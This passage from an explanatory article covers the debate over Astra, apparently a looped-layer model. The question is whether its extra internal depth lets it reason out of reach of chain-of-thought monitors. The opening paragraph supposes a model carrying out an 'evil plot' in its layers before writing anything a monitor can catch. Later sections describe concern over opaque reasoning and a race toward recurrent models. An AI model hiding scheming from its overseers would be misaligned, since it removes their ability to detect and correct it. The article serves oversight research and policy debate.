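Scott Alexander makes a similar argument on his blog Astral Codex Ten (2026). A four-layer model that runs its middle two layers three times has a depth of eight, and he considers it no worse for alignment than an ordinary eight-layer model. If an evil plot takes 1,000 layers of processing, a 100-layer model has to write down its progress, where a monitor can catch it. A model that can do all 1,000 before writing is dangerous whether it reaches that depth through loops or separate layers.

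Alexander also explains why a company wouldn't keep adding loops through a model's layers. A repeated layer adds processing but no new knowledge, and each loop uses computation that could go toward more written reasoning. Replacing the chain of thought entirely would require a model to learn a kind of thinking it can't pick up from human text.

The comparison is sound for two models of equal depth, but Arike gives a reason to worry more about loops. Making an ordinary model deeper slows its whole training run, and nobody can add layers once the model is in use. A developer can, however, train a looped model with few loops and increase the number later. Ryan Greenblatt calls this a "dial". Before Pachocki's reply, he had written that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development" for AI safety so far. Afterwards he welcomed the information about depth but asked whether a little fine-tuning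 would let Astra use many more loops, and whether the design makes it natural to add far more in the next model. He would find the change much less concerning if the answer to both were no.

He also asked whether Astra's opaque reasoning was above trend. The system card came out soon after, and he wrote that the model seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head", according to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026).

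That result also supports an objection from Geoffrey Irving, whom Arike quotes. Irving has been asking experts in circuit complexity whether limiting a model's depth limits what it can work out in secret. So far they agree that the limit has to be very low to achieve much. Astra's unaided maths horizon was almost nine times Sol's even though its depth stayed within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so the depth figure did not predict the jump, whatever caused it.

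### The fear of a race

Many critics worry more about the precedent than about Astra. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research fears that OpenAI has started a race towards increasingly recurrent models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that even if OpenAI goes no further, "others might". Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Adler overstates how firm the line was, since neither the 2025 paper nor the Frontier Model Forum's brief ruled out such architectures.

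Mowshowitz wants binding rules if nothing else prevents a race, but he also warns against exaggeration, because competitors who believe that Astra reasons in "neuralese" may feel free to build models that really do. Pachocki gave the same reason for replying so quickly. But according to Mowshowitz, Pachocki wrote in a later essay, "An Alien Mind", that OpenAI's ability to rely on CoT monitoring is "progressively diminishing". Mowshowitz finds this alarming because OpenAI's main plan for oversight still depends on that monitoring.

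Public research gives some reason to doubt that loop counts will climb into the hundreds. Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026, uses two loops, and an AI-written literature summary that Arike requested describes it as the largest looped model up to then. Arike hasn't read most of the papers and doesn't know whether the pattern holds at Astra's scale. Companies have a commercial reason to hide reasoning because, as Kahn notes, doing so makes it harder for a competitor to train a cheaper model on the outputs.

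Kokotajlo wants Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard, which he says will need both political will and "thoughtful technical specifications." Astra shows why the details matter. A rule that allowed twice GPT-4's depth would have permitted the model. The verified depth figures that Redwood Research called for would have given little cause for alarm without the accompanying tests of monitorability. A rule based on unaided capability could have detected the change, provided that evaluators ran the test before release and agreed on how to score a model whose abilities exceeded what their benchmarks could measure.
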